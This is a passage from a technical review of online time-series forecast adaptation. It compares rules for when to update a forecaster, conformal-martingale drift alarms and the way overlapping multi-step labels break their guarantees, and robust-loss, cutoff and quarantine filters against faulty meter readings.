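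The preprint's main claim about computation is that AdaptLSTM needs 20 percent of what updating at every step requires. That 20 percent is a setting, the share of machines that the method marks as priorities at each update. It doesn't measure computing time, and the method computes the gradient on all machines anyway. When Miao and colleagues varied the share from 10 to 100 percent, the reported computation changed with it, but the number of updates stayed at 42 and the error barely changed. This is also why their table lists 43 scheduled updates at 100 percent of the computation and 42 triggered ones at 20 percent.

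AdaptLSTM made about an eighth as many updates, but each took 41 milliseconds instead of 9, so total running time fell by only 25 percent, from 3.37 to 2.53 seconds.

### Small updates until an alarm, then a large one

A trigger can also decide how thoroughly to retrain. The method of Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Concept Shift in Online Time Series Forecasting*, called D³A, updates the forecaster at every step and retrains it more heavily after an alarm. The alarm depends on

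$$z = \frac{\tilde\mu - \mu}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}}$$

where μ̃ is the mean of the most recent losses, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all n losses since the last reset. If z exceeds a threshold, D³A fine-tunes all the weights on the recent samples, together with older samples to which it has added random noise. It then clears the list of losses.

Dividing by σ makes the alarm less sensitive on noisy streams, but the formula also makes it more sensitive as the list grows. If recent losses are a tenth of a standard deviation above average, z is 1 after 100 losses and 10 after 10,000. D³A limits this by also retraining and clearing the list at fixed intervals. Zhang and colleagues add that these resets help because a run of outliers raises μ and can hide later drift.

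In tests with delayed labels, D³A reduced the squared error of three online forecasters by 22 to 33 percent. These figures combine the benefits of the alarm and the extra training, so they do not isolate the effect of timing. A false alarm is also more harmful in D³A than in AdaptLSTM, because it starts a full round of fine-tuning on the samples that contain the fault.

*Black-Mamba*, a preprint, tries to prevent false alarms by requiring evidence to build up. Soriano, Tonellotto and Gotta (2026), in *Black-Mamba*, use a leaky accumulator:

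$$u_t = \lambda u_{t-1} + s_t$$

Here s_t measures how surprising the latest error is, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, makes old evidence fade. The model updates when u reaches a threshold, and u is then reset or reduced.

In the meter example, s could be the error minus its normal value of 5, with λ at 0.8 and the threshold at 21. The spike raises u to about 20, just below the threshold, and a fifth of that evidence fades every hour. But the slow drift now triggers an update at hour 21 instead of hour 12. If the error rose permanently from 5 to 9, u would level off at 4/(1 − 0.8) = 20 and never trigger an update.

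On synthetic drift, Soriano and colleagues found that updating at every step had a squared error only 0.3 percent lower on average than their selective rule. On the standard real streams, both methods scored practically the same as the frozen model. Selective updating therefore cost little accuracy, but its resistance to faults rests on a mathematical argument which assumes that noise averages out to zero. Random spikes in both directions fit that assumption. A wrong scale factor does not. (The argument also gives a limit on the rate of false triggers, a kind of guarantee that the next section covers.)

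### Does a larger shift do more damage?

Triggers based on forecast error have to wait for outcomes. A trigger that compares the distributions of recent and earlier inputs can react immediately, but it is useful only if a change in the inputs is a good sign that the forecasts have become worse.

In the preprint *Severe but Harmless*, Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) measured how much the errors of two frozen foundation models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, changed under nine shifts in three traffic datasets. The shifts were between weekdays and weekends, peak and off-peak hours, and one group of sensors and another. Their main measure of a shift's size was the Wasserstein-1 distance, the average distance by which readings must move to turn one distribution into the other.

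In seven of the nine cases, the errors stayed the same or fell. The table shows the dataset with the clearest mismatch, LargeST-SD, which records vehicle counts.

| Shift | Wasserstein-1 distance | Change in Chronos-2's error | Change in TimesFM's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday to weekend | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
| One group of sensors to another | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |
| Peak to off-peak | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |

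Across all nine shifts, the rank correlation between size and damage was −0.47, but with so few cases this could easily be chance (p = 0.20). The correlation disappeared when Bishi and colleagues accounted for some periods being easier to forecast than others, so the size of a shift did not predict the damage.

Part of the explanation is that both models standardise each context window before forecasting and reverse the operation afterwards. For such a model f,

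$$f(ax + b) = a\,f(x) + b \qquad (a > 0)$$

If every reading rises by b, the forecast also rises by b and the error does not change. The Wasserstein distance is still b, which can be large. A trigger based on this distance would cause unnecessary updates.

The formula applies once the whole context window has shifted, so forecasts may be less accurate during the transition. The weekend results are consistent with this. Chronos-2's error was 67 percent higher on Saturdays, when its context of just over five days contained mostly weekdays, but only 2 percent higher on Sundays, when the context also included a Saturday.

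Bishi and colleagues also tried to improve the weekend forecasts with an adapter that took one gradient step on each context window, without using outcomes. The adapter had helped on weekday validation data, but it raised Chronos-2's weekend MAE from 26.14 to 27.80. Switching to a historical average on weekends reduced the MAE to 21.57. Because weekends are known in advance, this switch needed no detector or update.

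The study covers only traffic, two models and regular regime changes, and it did not run an actual update trigger. A model without this standardisation could respond more strongly to a change in level. Input distance also cannot distinguish a wrong scale factor from a real change in load. DynaTTA instead uses the estimated shift to adjust how strongly the model adapts, which the section on step size covers.

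### Two opposite responses to uncertainty

High uncertainty can mean that conditions are new and the model should adapt, or that the data are unreliable and the model should not learn from them. Researchers have built update triggers on both interpretations.

Wen, Chen and Feng (2026), in *Online Irregular Multivariate Time Series Forecasting via Uncertainty-Driven Dual-Expert Calibration*, a KDD conference paper, take the first view. They forecast series with uneven gaps between readings, such as measurements from intensive-care patients. A small network estimates the error of each forecast from the input and the forecast itself, and this estimate serves as the uncertainty. An update takes place when the average for a batch exceeds

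$$\mu + 0.75\,\sigma$$

where μ and σ are a running mean and standard deviation of the uncertainty. The method, UNDER-CALI, also guards against the second possibility. It trains one adapter on the less uncertain samples and another on the rest, so that strange samples do not disturb the corrections for ordinary ones.

With the recommended settings, the method made about 15 percent fewer updates on average without a noticeable loss of accuracy. Across 21 forecasting models and four datasets, it reduced the average error in 79 of 84 combinations. In the worst of the five harmful cases, the Reformer model's squared error rose from 0.77 to 0.95.

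It is less clear how much the trigger contributes. In tests with one forecaster, Wen and colleagues replaced the trigger with random updates, and the error rose on all four datasets. But a single adapter trained on every batch came close to the full method. Its squared error was 0.4539 on climate data, compared with 0.4538 for the full method, and 0.4911 on one of the hospital datasets, compared with 0.4872.

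A running threshold also rises when uncertainty stays high. Suppose μ is 0.2, σ stays at 0.1, and a change permanently raises the uncertainty to 0.5. With the paper's setting, μ moves a quarter of the way to the new value with each batch. The trigger fires five times and then stops, even if the updates have not helped. This limits the number of updates during a long sensor fault, but it also ends adaptation to a real change that needs more than five updates.

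*Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, preprint, February 2026) uses the opposite rule and skips the gradient update when uncertainty is high. The method adapts only the scale and shift parameters in the model's normalisation layers, without labels. To measure uncertainty, it makes several slightly altered copies of the input, for example by adding small amounts of noise, and calculates the variance of the resulting forecasts. It skips the update if this variance exceeds the 80th percentile of its validation values.

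However, it still recalculates the normalisation layers' averages and variances from recent inputs, so a faulty episode can change the forecasts even when the rule works as intended.

Because this threshold is fixed, it fails in the opposite way from UNDER-CALI. On data like the validation set, it blocks about a fifth of the updates. If a lasting change keeps the uncertainty above the threshold, it blocks all of them, and the model stops learning just when it needs to adapt. The preprint is also inconsistent about the rule. Its method section and algorithm skip updates above the threshold, but in its description of the experiments, crossing the threshold triggers them.

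The results do not settle whether it is better to adapt the model or keep it frozen. The synthetic tests included bursts of noise, which are the closest thing to an anomaly in this section's experiments. But the main table lists only one adaptation method for each type of shift and omits the frozen model's error on the same shift. On two funds that track US stock indices, gradient adaptation had a significantly higher forecast loss than the frozen model.

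Neither rule can distinguish the cold store from the wrong scale factor. A stuck sensor might even satisfy both, because its readings are smooth and plausible, so the model may be confident about them.

### Spending a limited number of updates

The remaining approach is to update the model only if the expected benefit justifies the resources required. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) traces this idea to work by Žliobaitė and colleagues in 2015, which compared the benefit of an update with the resources it uses. *RCCDA* (2025) limits the average rate of updates, but it was tested on classification, not forecasting.

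The most direct test for forecasting is *Adapt Only When It Pays* (Wang, 2026), a preprint from June. Each run has a hard limit on computation for updates, and the adapter receives labels only after a delay. The paper measures success by *decision loss*, the loss that results from acting on the forecast. In one task, the forecast determines how much electrical capacity to reserve, and a shortage adds four times as much loss as a surplus of the same size.

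When a label arrives, the trigger calculates the score

$$s = \text{decision loss} - \rho \times \text{MSE}$$

and updates if s is higher than a set share of earlier scores and the budget has not run out. The factor ρ is either 0 or 4 in the electricity tests, and Wang chose between the two on an earlier part of each stream.

With equal computation, this rule had a lower decision loss than updating at every opportunity, on a fixed schedule or after a drift alarm. Its loss was lower in all 20 test blocks in each of the 12 comparisons on the ETT data. In a bike-sharing task, its loss was also lower than that of updating at random times in 17 of 20 blocks, which is evidence that the timing mattered. But when the task was to reserve bicycles for the coming hours, the decision loss fell while the MSE rose, so an operator who also uses the forecasts for other purposes could lose accuracy there.

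The score measures how bad the last forecast was, not how much an update would help. Wang also tried to estimate the benefit directly by making a trial update on one recent batch, testing it on another and then restoring the model. When the trials counted against the budget, this method did worse than the simple score. On financial data, neither approach beat the stronger frozen models.

A faulty reading can make a forecast look very costly. With ρ at 0, the trigger would prioritize the fault and use scarce updates on it. A positive ρ penalizes errors that add to the MSE. For example, if a shortage of e standard deviations costs 4e and adds e² to the MSE, the score with ρ at 4 is 4e − 4e², which is highest at an error of half a standard deviation and negative above one. The trigger would then no longer prioritize large spikes, but it would also stop prioritizing the first labels after a large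 real change.

Under all these rules, the only options are updating and doing nothing. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* adds alerts and rollbacks, each with its own cost. An alert would suit the jump at nine on Tuesday, because calling the customer could reveal the new cold store long before the readings do.

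## Can an alarm for harmful change carry a statistical guarantee?

Most triggers use a hand-tuned threshold, such as 1.5 times the normal error, and nothing limits how often they fire when the stream has not changed. Running an ordinary significance test every hour doesn't solve this, because at the usual 5 percent level it would raise about 438 false alarms a year on an unchanged stream.

A *conformal test martingale* gives a much stronger guarantee. It limits the probability of any false alarm, however long the run, to a chosen value α. It doesn't assume that the errors follow a normal distribution or any other particular one, but it does make one assumption about their order, which forecasts that cover many steps violate.

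### Betting against normal errors

The monitor repeats four steps each time a label matures:

1. **Score.** It computes a number that grows with the forecast's error.
2. **Rank.** It compares the new score with the n earlier ones and turns the rank into a p-value,

$$p = \frac{G + u\,(1 + E)}{n + 1}$$

where G is the number of earlier scores that are larger, E is the number that are exactly equal, and u is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 4 of 99 earlier scores are larger and none is equal, p lies between 0.04 and 0.05.

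3. **Bet.** It starts with a wealth of 1 in play money and multiplies this wealth by a factor that is large when p is small, for example 0.5p^(−0.5).
4. **Alarm.** It raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05.

With this bet, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 0.5/0.1 = 5. Two such values in a row take it from 1 to 25, past the limit of 20. A p-value of 0.25 leaves the wealth unchanged, and larger values reduce it by at most half.

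The guarantee requires *exchangeable* scores. *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line* (2012) defines exchangeability as having a joint probability distribution that stays the same under any permutation, which means the order of the scores carries no information. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but scores that rise over time or follow a weekly cycle are not.

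If the scores are exchangeable, the newest is equally likely to take any rank, so the p-values are uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of each other. The bet is then fair, because its average payoff is

$$\int_0^1 0.5\,p^{-0.5}\,dp = 1$$

A process whose expected next value equals its present value is a *martingale*. For a martingale M that starts at 1 and never becomes negative, *Ville's inequality* limits the chance of ever reaching a high value:

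$$P\Big(\sup_t M_t \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\Big) \le \alpha$$

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a slightly more general form that also covers games that lose money on average. The bound holds because if a player could reach 20 with a probability above 1/20, stopping at that moment would give an expected wealth above 1, which is impossible in a fair game.

The bound covers only false alarms, and detection can be slow. The example bet shrinks the wealth by about 18 percent per normal score, so an alarm takes 14 p-values of 0.01 after 100 normal scores and 122 after 1,000. The high errors also join the ranking, so they gradually stop looking unusual. The September 2026 preprint *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* proves that the standard methods can detect changes far later than necessary even when the observations are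 independent. It also constructs alternatives whose delay grows only logarithmically.

An alarm is evidence that the scores are not exchangeable, but the change behind it may not be harmful. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) tests for harm more directly. Its method raises an alarm when a lower bound on the adapted models' average loss exceeds an upper bound on the original model's loss on its source data. The method works without labels, but it assumes that observations in the stream are independent, and hourly load observations are not.

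### Letting the bet steer the updates

*Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) uses a betting martingale both to detect change and to drive adaptation. Its method, POEM, adapts image classifiers without labels, so its score is the entropy of the predicted class probabilities, which is high when the probabilities are spread evenly across classes.

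POEM first records the distribution of entropies on held-out images from the original source. For each new image, it finds the position u of the entropy in that distribution, so u = 0.9 means that 90 percent of the source images had a lower entropy. Its bet is

$$b(u) = 1 + \epsilon\,(u - 0.5)$$

where ε lies between −2 and 2 and depends only on past images. If recent entropies have been high, POEM learns a positive ε, and the wealth grows as long as they stay high.

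The same ε sets the target for the update. POEM replaces u with ½εu² + (1 − ε/2)u and trains the classifier towards the entropy at that new position. With ε = 1 and u = 0.9, the target is the 85.5th percentile. With ε = 0, the target equals the current entropy, so the classifier does not change. This limits unnecessary updates. In tests on images from the original source, ε stayed near zero and the parameters barely moved.

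On strongly corrupted ImageNet pictures, POEM raised one classifier's accuracy from 51.65 to 67.36 percent, compared with 64.14 percent for the best competing method. On a second classifier, it beat that method by only 0.27 percentage points. Bar and colleagues also found that adaptation gradually limits the growth of the martingale, as intended, because POEM is designed to bring the entropies back to their original distribution. But this also makes the monitor less likely to raise an alarm as the model adapts, whether or not the model has learned the right thing.

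A forecaster could use the same arrangement with forecast errors instead of entropies. Han and colleagues call this self-monitored adaptation, and they test in a preprint whether the guarantee holds in multi-step forecasting.

### Consecutive forecasts share their outcomes

Forecasts issued an hour apart share 95 of their 96 outcomes, so one unusual hour can increase the error of 96 forecasts in a row.

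Four scores in a row among the highest 5 percent multiply the wealth from the bets by at least 25. If the scores are independent, the chance of such a run starting at any given point is 1 in 160,000. But when each score shares 95 of its 96 terms with the previous one, a single high score makes several more very likely, and the monitor repeatedly counts the same few hours as new evidence.

In the idealised case, the forecaster is exactly right apart from independent noise, and a score is the sum of 96 squared errors. Two scores k steps apart share 96 − k of these terms. If each term has variance v, the covariance of the two scores is (96 − k)v and the variance of each is 96v, so

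$$\mathrm{corr}(s_i, s_{i+k}) = \frac{96-k}{96}, \qquad 0 \le k < 96$$

Exchangeability requires every pair of scores to have the same joint distribution. Here, neighbouring scores depend on each other but scores 96 steps apart are independent, so the exchangeability assumption fails even without any drift, fault or learning.

Han and colleagues measured the correlation between their Kalman adapter's scores on the real streams. The correlation falls faster than in the idealised case but, as in that case, reaches zero near the horizon.

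| Steps between forecasts | Shared outcomes | Correlation, idealised case | Correlation, real streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 24 | 72 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| 48 | 48 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 72 | 24 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

### A test that changes only the overlap

To isolate the effect of shared outcomes, Han and colleagues simulated two kinds of labels. With reused labels, each hour has one noise value, which appears in all 96 labels that contain that hour, as it would with a real meter. With independent labels, each forecast gets fresh noise for every hour. The forecasts and the size of the noise are the same in both cases. The simulated process never drifts, so every alarm is false.

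Each version had 60 runs of 20,000 steps at α = 0.05, so Ville's inequality limits the average number of runs with an alarm to at most three. The monitor ranked each score among all earlier ones and used a mixture of 19 bets of the form εp^(ε−1), with ε from 0.05 to 0.95. The ranges in the table come from three sets of random tie-breaks.

| Source of the scores | Labels | Runs with a false alarm, of 60 |
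|---|---|---|
| True forecast and noise level, no learning | Independent | 2–3 |
| True forecast and noise level, no learning | Reused | 58–59 |
| Learning adapter | Independent | 1–2 |
| Learning adapter | Reused | 54–55 |

In the rows without learning, the scorer has the exact truth, so the increase from 2 or 3 runs to 58 or 59 can only come from the overlap. Horizons of 24 and 192 steps gave nearly the same result.

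The adapter's own learning can also break the premise. In another simulation without drift, monitoring began while the adapter was still learning how noisy the labels were. As its noise estimate improved, its average score rose from about 90 to 96, so each new score ranked above most of the earlier ones. All 60 runs raised alarms, the first within 67 steps. Lengthening the warm-up from 500 to 2,000 steps removed every alarm. But the changing noise estimate did not explain the alarms on real data, where all 45 clean runs still raised alarms after Han and colleagues fixed the estimate.

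### What happened on real streams

Han and colleagues then replayed the standard process on real scores, using the same 45 combinations of model, stream and seed as in their contamination test but without injected faults. They ran each combination with immediate and delayed labels, and with a learned and a fixed noise estimate, for a total of 180 runs. The wealth crossed the limit in all 180, whereas exchangeable scores would have produced at most nine crossings on average.

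Some of these crossings may reflect real changes, since nobody knows exactly when the real streams drifted. But an alarm that goes off in every run, typically within about 140 steps when labels are delayed, is useless to an operator. A stricter limit did not help, since the wealth crossed it in all 90 runs with a learned noise estimate even when α was one in a million.

Changing the bet made more difference but did not solve the problem. The example bet 0.5p^(−0.5) crossed in 43 of those 90 runs, while 0.1p^(−0.9) crossed in only five, about as many as the guarantee allows. However, the second bet loses money whenever p is above 0.077. By 60 percent of the way through each run, it had lost so much that it could not have recovered within the next 960 steps, even after a large change.

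Switching off the adapter did not restore the guarantee either. When Han and colleagues scored the errors of the frozen models, the wealth crossed the alarm threshold in all 45 runs. It still crossed in 39 of 45 when they divided each error by its recent typical size.

One reason is overlap, because the frozen model's forecasts share outcomes too. Another is that real forecast errors persist. If a cold spell raises demand for a week, a frozen model may forecast too low every day that week. Han and colleagues measured the correlation between the errors of consecutive forecasts at the same number of steps ahead. The median over the horizon ranged from 0.72 to 0.98 across streams and models. These errors belong to different hours, so they share no outcome.

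An adapter can add to this dependence. On Weather, the frozen model's scaled errors crossed the alarm threshold in three of nine runs, while the adapter's scores crossed it in all nine. On the other four streams, both crossed it in every run. ORCA, the adapter that beat the frozen model on most of these streams, also produced crossings in all 45 runs, so the failure isn't limited to adapters that make forecasts worse.

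Other monitors had similar trouble. Han and colleagues replayed WATCH, a martingale that reweights earlier scores to allow for changes in the inputs, and it crossed its alarm threshold in all 180 runs. A more traditional detector, calibrated to allow for correlated scores, still raised alarms in 144 of them.

### Using only every 96th score

The obvious fix is to score only forecasts that share no outcomes. A monitor could score the forecast issued at midnight on Monday, skip the next 95 hourly forecasts, and then score the one issued at midnight on Friday.

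In the idealised case without learning, this restores the full guarantee. Each score depends on its own block of 96 independent noise values, so the scores are independent and have the same distribution. Han and colleagues prove that Ville's bound applies to these scores.

Thinning also greatly reduced crossings on the real streams. With delayed labels and a learned noise estimate, the wealth crossed in 4.4 percent of the thinned sequences, compared with 67.3 percent of equally long sequences of consecutive scores. The thinned figure is below 5 percent, but it doesn't show that the guarantee holds, because it averages over all 96 possible starting points in each run, and these sequences come from the same stream. The rate was also uneven, at 19.1 percent on Weather.

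Scores can still be dependent for two reasons. A learning adapter's parameters carry information from every past label, so its scores can be related even if their labels don't overlap. Real errors can also stay correlated for longer than 96 steps. Electricity, for example, has a weekly cycle, and its scores have a correlation of 0.29 when they are 168 hours apart. When Han and colleagues thinned the frozen models' errors, using one randomly chosen starting point per run, the wealth still crossed the alarm threshold in 26 of 45 clean runs.

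Thinning also reduces alarms simply because the monitor checks less often. In live tests with delayed labels, a monitor that used every 96th score raised alarms in 10 of 45 clean runs, while one that used every score raised alarms in all 45. But the thinned monitor raised only 17 percent fewer alarms per score.

Running 96 monitors, one for each starting point, would recover the discarded scores, but averaging their wealth does not preserve the guarantee, as Choe and Ramdas (2024) explain in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*. Each monitor's bets are fair to someone who knows only that monitor's past scores. An operator who follows all 96 knows more, because the monitor that scored the one o'clock forecast has already used 95 of the outcomes in the two o'clock forecast. Choe and Ramdas show how to convert each monitor's evidence with functions called adjusters before combining it. Raising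 each monitor's limit from 20 to 96 × 20 = 1,920 is simpler and keeps the total false-alarm probability below 5 percent if the premise holds for all 96.

Even with a single monitor, evidence accumulates slowly. The ETTh2 test stream lasts about a year and a half but contains only 134 non-overlapping forecasts. A new record error is guaranteed a p-value of 0.01 or less once there are 99 earlier scores, and collecting those takes more than a year on an hourly stream.

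### How an adapter hides a lasting change

When a wrong scale factor makes the meter read 50 kilowatt-hours too high, the offset adapter from the earlier example learns to reproduce the mistake. Its error against the meter readings falls from 50 to below 5 in 22 updates, while the frozen model's error stays at 50. A monitor of the adapter's errors therefore soon shows nothing unusual, although the meter is still wrong.

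Han and colleagues tested this with a lasting change. From 60 percent of the way through each test stream, they moved every label by a fixed amount, either one or three units of the robust standard deviation. After the larger change, the adapter's scores rose to between 7 and 42 times their previous average on the four streams other than Weather. This lasted for about 96 steps. Over the next 96, the scores were only 0.11 to 0.33 times that average, because the adapter had raised its estimate of the noise or overshot in some other way. (Han and colleagues report the overshoot but do not isolate its cause.)

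Thinning therefore works badly with self-monitoring, because a monitor that reads one score every 96 steps gets at most one high score before the adapter has adjusted to the change. By contrast, the frozen models' scores stayed at 14 to 17 times their earlier average for at least 2,000 steps after the smaller change, and at about 130 times after the larger one.

### Monitoring the frozen model instead

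For this comparison, Han and colleagues used an *e-detector*. Like a martingale, it accumulates evidence from bets, but it is designed for changes that may begin at any time, so a long period without change does not use up its wealth. Its guarantee also differs from a martingale's in that, with exchangeable scores, a limit of 400 would mean that at least 400 scores pass on average before the first false alarm.

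The detector used every 96th score. After the smaller change, it raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs on the frozen model's errors and in none of 45 on the adapter's errors. After the larger change, it did so in all 45 runs on the frozen model's errors and again in none on the adapter's. It raised no alarms in the 45 unchanged streams over the same 960-step period.

The successes after the smaller change were unevenly spread. Within 480 steps, the detector found the change in every run on ETTh2, ETTm1 and Traffic, but in none on Electricity or Weather. The limit also involves a trade-off, as the results for frozen errors after the smaller change show:

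| Alarm limit | Alarms within 960 steps, of 45 | Same period without the change, of 45 | Median delay in steps | Alarms per complete unchanged run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 39 | 7 | 171 | 2.62 |
| 400 | 28 | 0 | 405 | 0.76 |
| 4,000 | 28 | 0 | 555 | 0.29 |

The last column matters because false alarms may have occurred elsewhere even if one period of 960 steps had none. The detector's formal guarantee does not apply, since the frozen errors are still dependent after thinning. The false-alarm rates here were measured on five streams, and an operator would have to measure them again on any new stream.

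A high error from the frozen model shows that the stream no longer fits that model, but not whether the cause is drift or an anomaly, or whether the adapter is doing harm, which the operator may also want to know.

The main drawback of thinning is delay. When Han and colleagues ran the detector live with a limit of 400, it eventually raised an alarm in 43 of 45 runs after the smaller change, compared with 8 of 45 over the same part of the unchanged streams. The median delay was 405 steps with immediate labels and 501 with realistic label timing, which is about three weeks on an hourly stream. Running the detector on all 96 starting points in parallel cut the delay to 15 steps or less but also produced 260 to 280 alarms per unchanged run.

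## Which observations should the model learn from?

Even a well-timed update can train on a bad reading, because triggers and alarms don't keep bad readings out of the training data. A reliability filter limits how much each sample can change the model.

Suppose an update uses four residuals, 1, −1, 2 and 20, in units of the forecaster's typical error. If the adapter is a single offset that minimises the squared error, each residual pulls the offset by its own value. The average pull is 5.5, but it would be 0.67 without the residual of 20.

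### The same four residuals under each filter

A *robust loss* grows more slowly than the square when errors are large. The best known is the Huber loss, which PETSA uses. For a residual r and a limit δ, the loss and its gradient are

$$L_\delta(r)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 r^2 & |r|\le\delta\\ \delta\,(|r|-\tfrac12\delta) & |r|>\delta\end{cases}\qquad L'_\delta(r)=\begin{cases} r & |r|\le\delta\\ \delta\,\mathrm{sign}(r) & |r|>\delta\end{cases}$$

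With δ = 2, the residual of 20 produces no larger a gradient than a residual of 2. With the absolute error, every nonzero residual produces a gradient of 1 or −1, regardless of its size.

*Clipping* each residual to the range from −2 to 2 before a squared-error update has the same effect as this Huber loss. But some methods clip a whole label at once, shrinking all its residuals by the same factor until their length, √(Σr²), is within a limit. The four residuals have a length of 20.1, so a limit of 4 shrinks each to about a fifth of its size. The bad reading keeps its share of the update, while the good readings lose most of their influence.

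*Down-weighting* multiplies each residual by a weight that falls as the residual grows. With the weight 1/(1 + (r/2)²), the weighted residual is largest at r = 2 and shrinks beyond it. A *hard cutoff* ignores every residual above a limit. *Quarantine* withholds these residuals until later readings show whether the change lasts.

| Filter | Pull of 1 | Pull of −1 | Pull of 2 | Pull of 20 | Average |
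|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (squared error) | 1 | −1 | 2 | 20 | 5.50 |
| Huber loss, or clipping each residual at 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Clipping the whole label to a length of 4 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.40 | 3.97 | 1.09 |
| Down-weighting | 0.80 | −0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Hard cutoff above 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Quarantine above 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | on hold | 0.50 for now |

Limiting each observation's influence also slows the recovery from a fault. In the earlier example, a wrong scale factor made the meter read 50 kilowatt-hours too high for two days, and the offset rose to 49.7. With a Huber limit of 5 kilowatt-hours, the offset can move by at most 0.5 an hour in either direction, so it reaches only 24. After the repair, however, it takes 39 correct readings to fall below 5, compared with 22 without the limit. If the extra 50 kilowatt-hours come from a real cold store,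 the offset needs 90 hours to get within 5 of the new level, compared with 22 without the limit.

These filters limit the residual but not the input. In the earlier slope example, a sensor that reported 10 instead of 1 moved the slope from 1 to −8. With a Huber limit of 2, the same reading moves it to −1, which is still badly wrong.

### Filters from offline training and image classification

Forecasting researchers first studied corrupted data in ordinary training. In *RobustTSF* (ICLR 2024), Cheng, Wen and colleagues defined three types of anomaly: a constant added to the reading, a constant that replaces the reading (as when a system fills in missing values), and random Gaussian noise. They analysed which losses tolerate these anomalies and combined the absolute error with sample selection, which drops training windows whose readings stray too far from a smooth trend.

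Their method trains a model once on recorded history, so it can judge a suspicious reading by the readings before and after it. The newest reading in a live stream has no later readings to compare it with, and a departure from the old trend may be the start of a new trend.

Sample filtering in test-time adaptation comes from image classification. EATA (Niu, Wu et al., 2022) discards every image whose predicted class probabilities have entropy above 0.4 ln C, where C is the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, the limit is 2.8 and the highest possible entropy is 6.9. Among the remaining images, EATA gives more weight to those with lower entropy and skips those whose predictions resemble its predictions for images it has already learned from. SAR (Niu et al., 2023) also filters by entropy, because uncertain images can produce large, noisy gradients. SAR adds an optimiser that searches for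 parameters where small changes barely affect the loss.

This kind of filter suits a classifier that learns without labels, because the classifier uses its own predictions as targets, and uncertain predictions make poor targets. A forecaster's target is instead a meter reading. A large residual doesn't show whether the reading or the forecast is wrong. If the forecast is wrong, the sample is one of the most useful to learn from.

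The limit is also harder to set for a residual, which has no maximum and whose normal size changes with the season and the load. Entropy can't exceed ln C, so a fixed fraction of that maximum is a natural choice.

### After a real change, the first readings look like faults

If the adapter ignores any reading with a residual above 30 kilowatt-hours, it won't learn from a faulty meter that reads 50 too high. But it will also ignore the first reading after a customer switches on a cold store that adds 50 kilowatt-hours to each reading. Since the adapter learns nothing from that reading, the next residual is again 50, and the cutoff rejects every later reading too.

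A cutoff can also preserve an error. Suppose the meter drifts upward by 0.5 every hour for 100 hours, until it reads 50 too high. The offset lags the drift by only about 5, so the cutoff rejects none of these readings. When a technician repairs the meter, the readings drop by 50 at once. Each correct reading is now about 45 below the adapted forecast, so the cutoff rejects it, and the offset stays about 45 too high. If the cutoff used the frozen model's residuals instead, it would accept the repaired readings but still reject those affected by the cold store.

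Quarantine delays the decision about whether to learn from an observation until later observations can inform it. *Robust Outlier Detection and Low-Latency Concept Drift Adaptation for Data Stream Regression* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, preprint, December 2025) proposes a method of this kind. It is meant to prevent extreme outliers from distorting the fitted model, which can hide real drift, and to avoid needless resets when a run of outliers looks like drift.

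Their method fits a robust regression to a window of data and computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its residuals. A new absolute residual triggers a warning above μ + 2σ and counts as a possible outlier above μ + 2.6σ. For a meter with a μ of 0 and a σ of 5 kilowatt-hours, these limits are 10 and 13. If the residual at nine o'clock is 20, the method continues as follows:

1. **Wait for ten o'clock.** One reading can't show whether the change lasts, so the method makes no decision at nine.
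2. **Check for an outlier.** If the ten o'clock residual is below 10, the method marks the nine o'clock reading as an outlier and excludes it. It would also exclude a residual between 10 and 13, but only as a warning.
3. **Pass the residual on.** If the ten o'clock residual is also above 10, the nine o'clock residual goes to a drift detector, which updates a running sum:

$$S \leftarrow (1-\tau)\,S + \tau\,(R-\bar R)$$

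Here R is the residual, R̄ is the average of all residuals the detector has received since its last reset, and τ sets how quickly the detector discounts old evidence. The detector also receives ordinary residuals.

4. **Decide on drift.** If S exceeds a threshold proportional to R̄, the method reports drift, clears the window and fits a new model.

Suppose τ is 0.2, the threshold equals R̄, and 50 earlier residuals averaged 4. S starts at 0, and the residuals at nine, ten and eleven o'clock are all 20. At ten, S is 3.1, below the threshold of 4.3. At eleven, S is 5.6, above the threshold of 4.6, so the method reports drift two hours after the change. It would have identified a single spike after one hour.

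The new model takes much longer because, in the published algorithm, the new regression window starts after the alarm and has to fill with fresh readings. The limits of 2σ and 2.6σ are approximations for windows of at least 100 readings, and an hourly stream would take about four days to produce that many.

With the settings above, a three-hour fault also causes a refit, as does a wrong scale factor. Slow drift, however, may fail to cause one. If the load rises just enough that residuals roughly alternate above and below the limit of 10, the method discards each high residual because a low one follows it, and only the low ones reach the drift detector. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the start of gradual drift can look like an outlier, but argue that persistent drift will eventually trigger the alarm. That should hold once most residuals are above the limit.

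The method assumes each outcome arrives at the same time as its input. With a 96-hour horizon, the check would have to use individual readings rather than whole labels. A single extreme reading appears in 96 consecutive labels, so a check based on label errors would classify it as a lasting change.

A quarantine also lengthens the label delay d. When labels take 96 hours to mature, a one-hour quarantine matters little, but a full day raises d from 96 to 120 hours.

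### Filters against spikes

The contamination test of Han and colleagues shows what filters achieve when the fault is known. They added filters to the Kalman adapter and repeated the runs with contaminated labels. The filters use a score for each label,

$$s=\sum_{h=1}^{96}\frac{e_h^2}{S_h}$$

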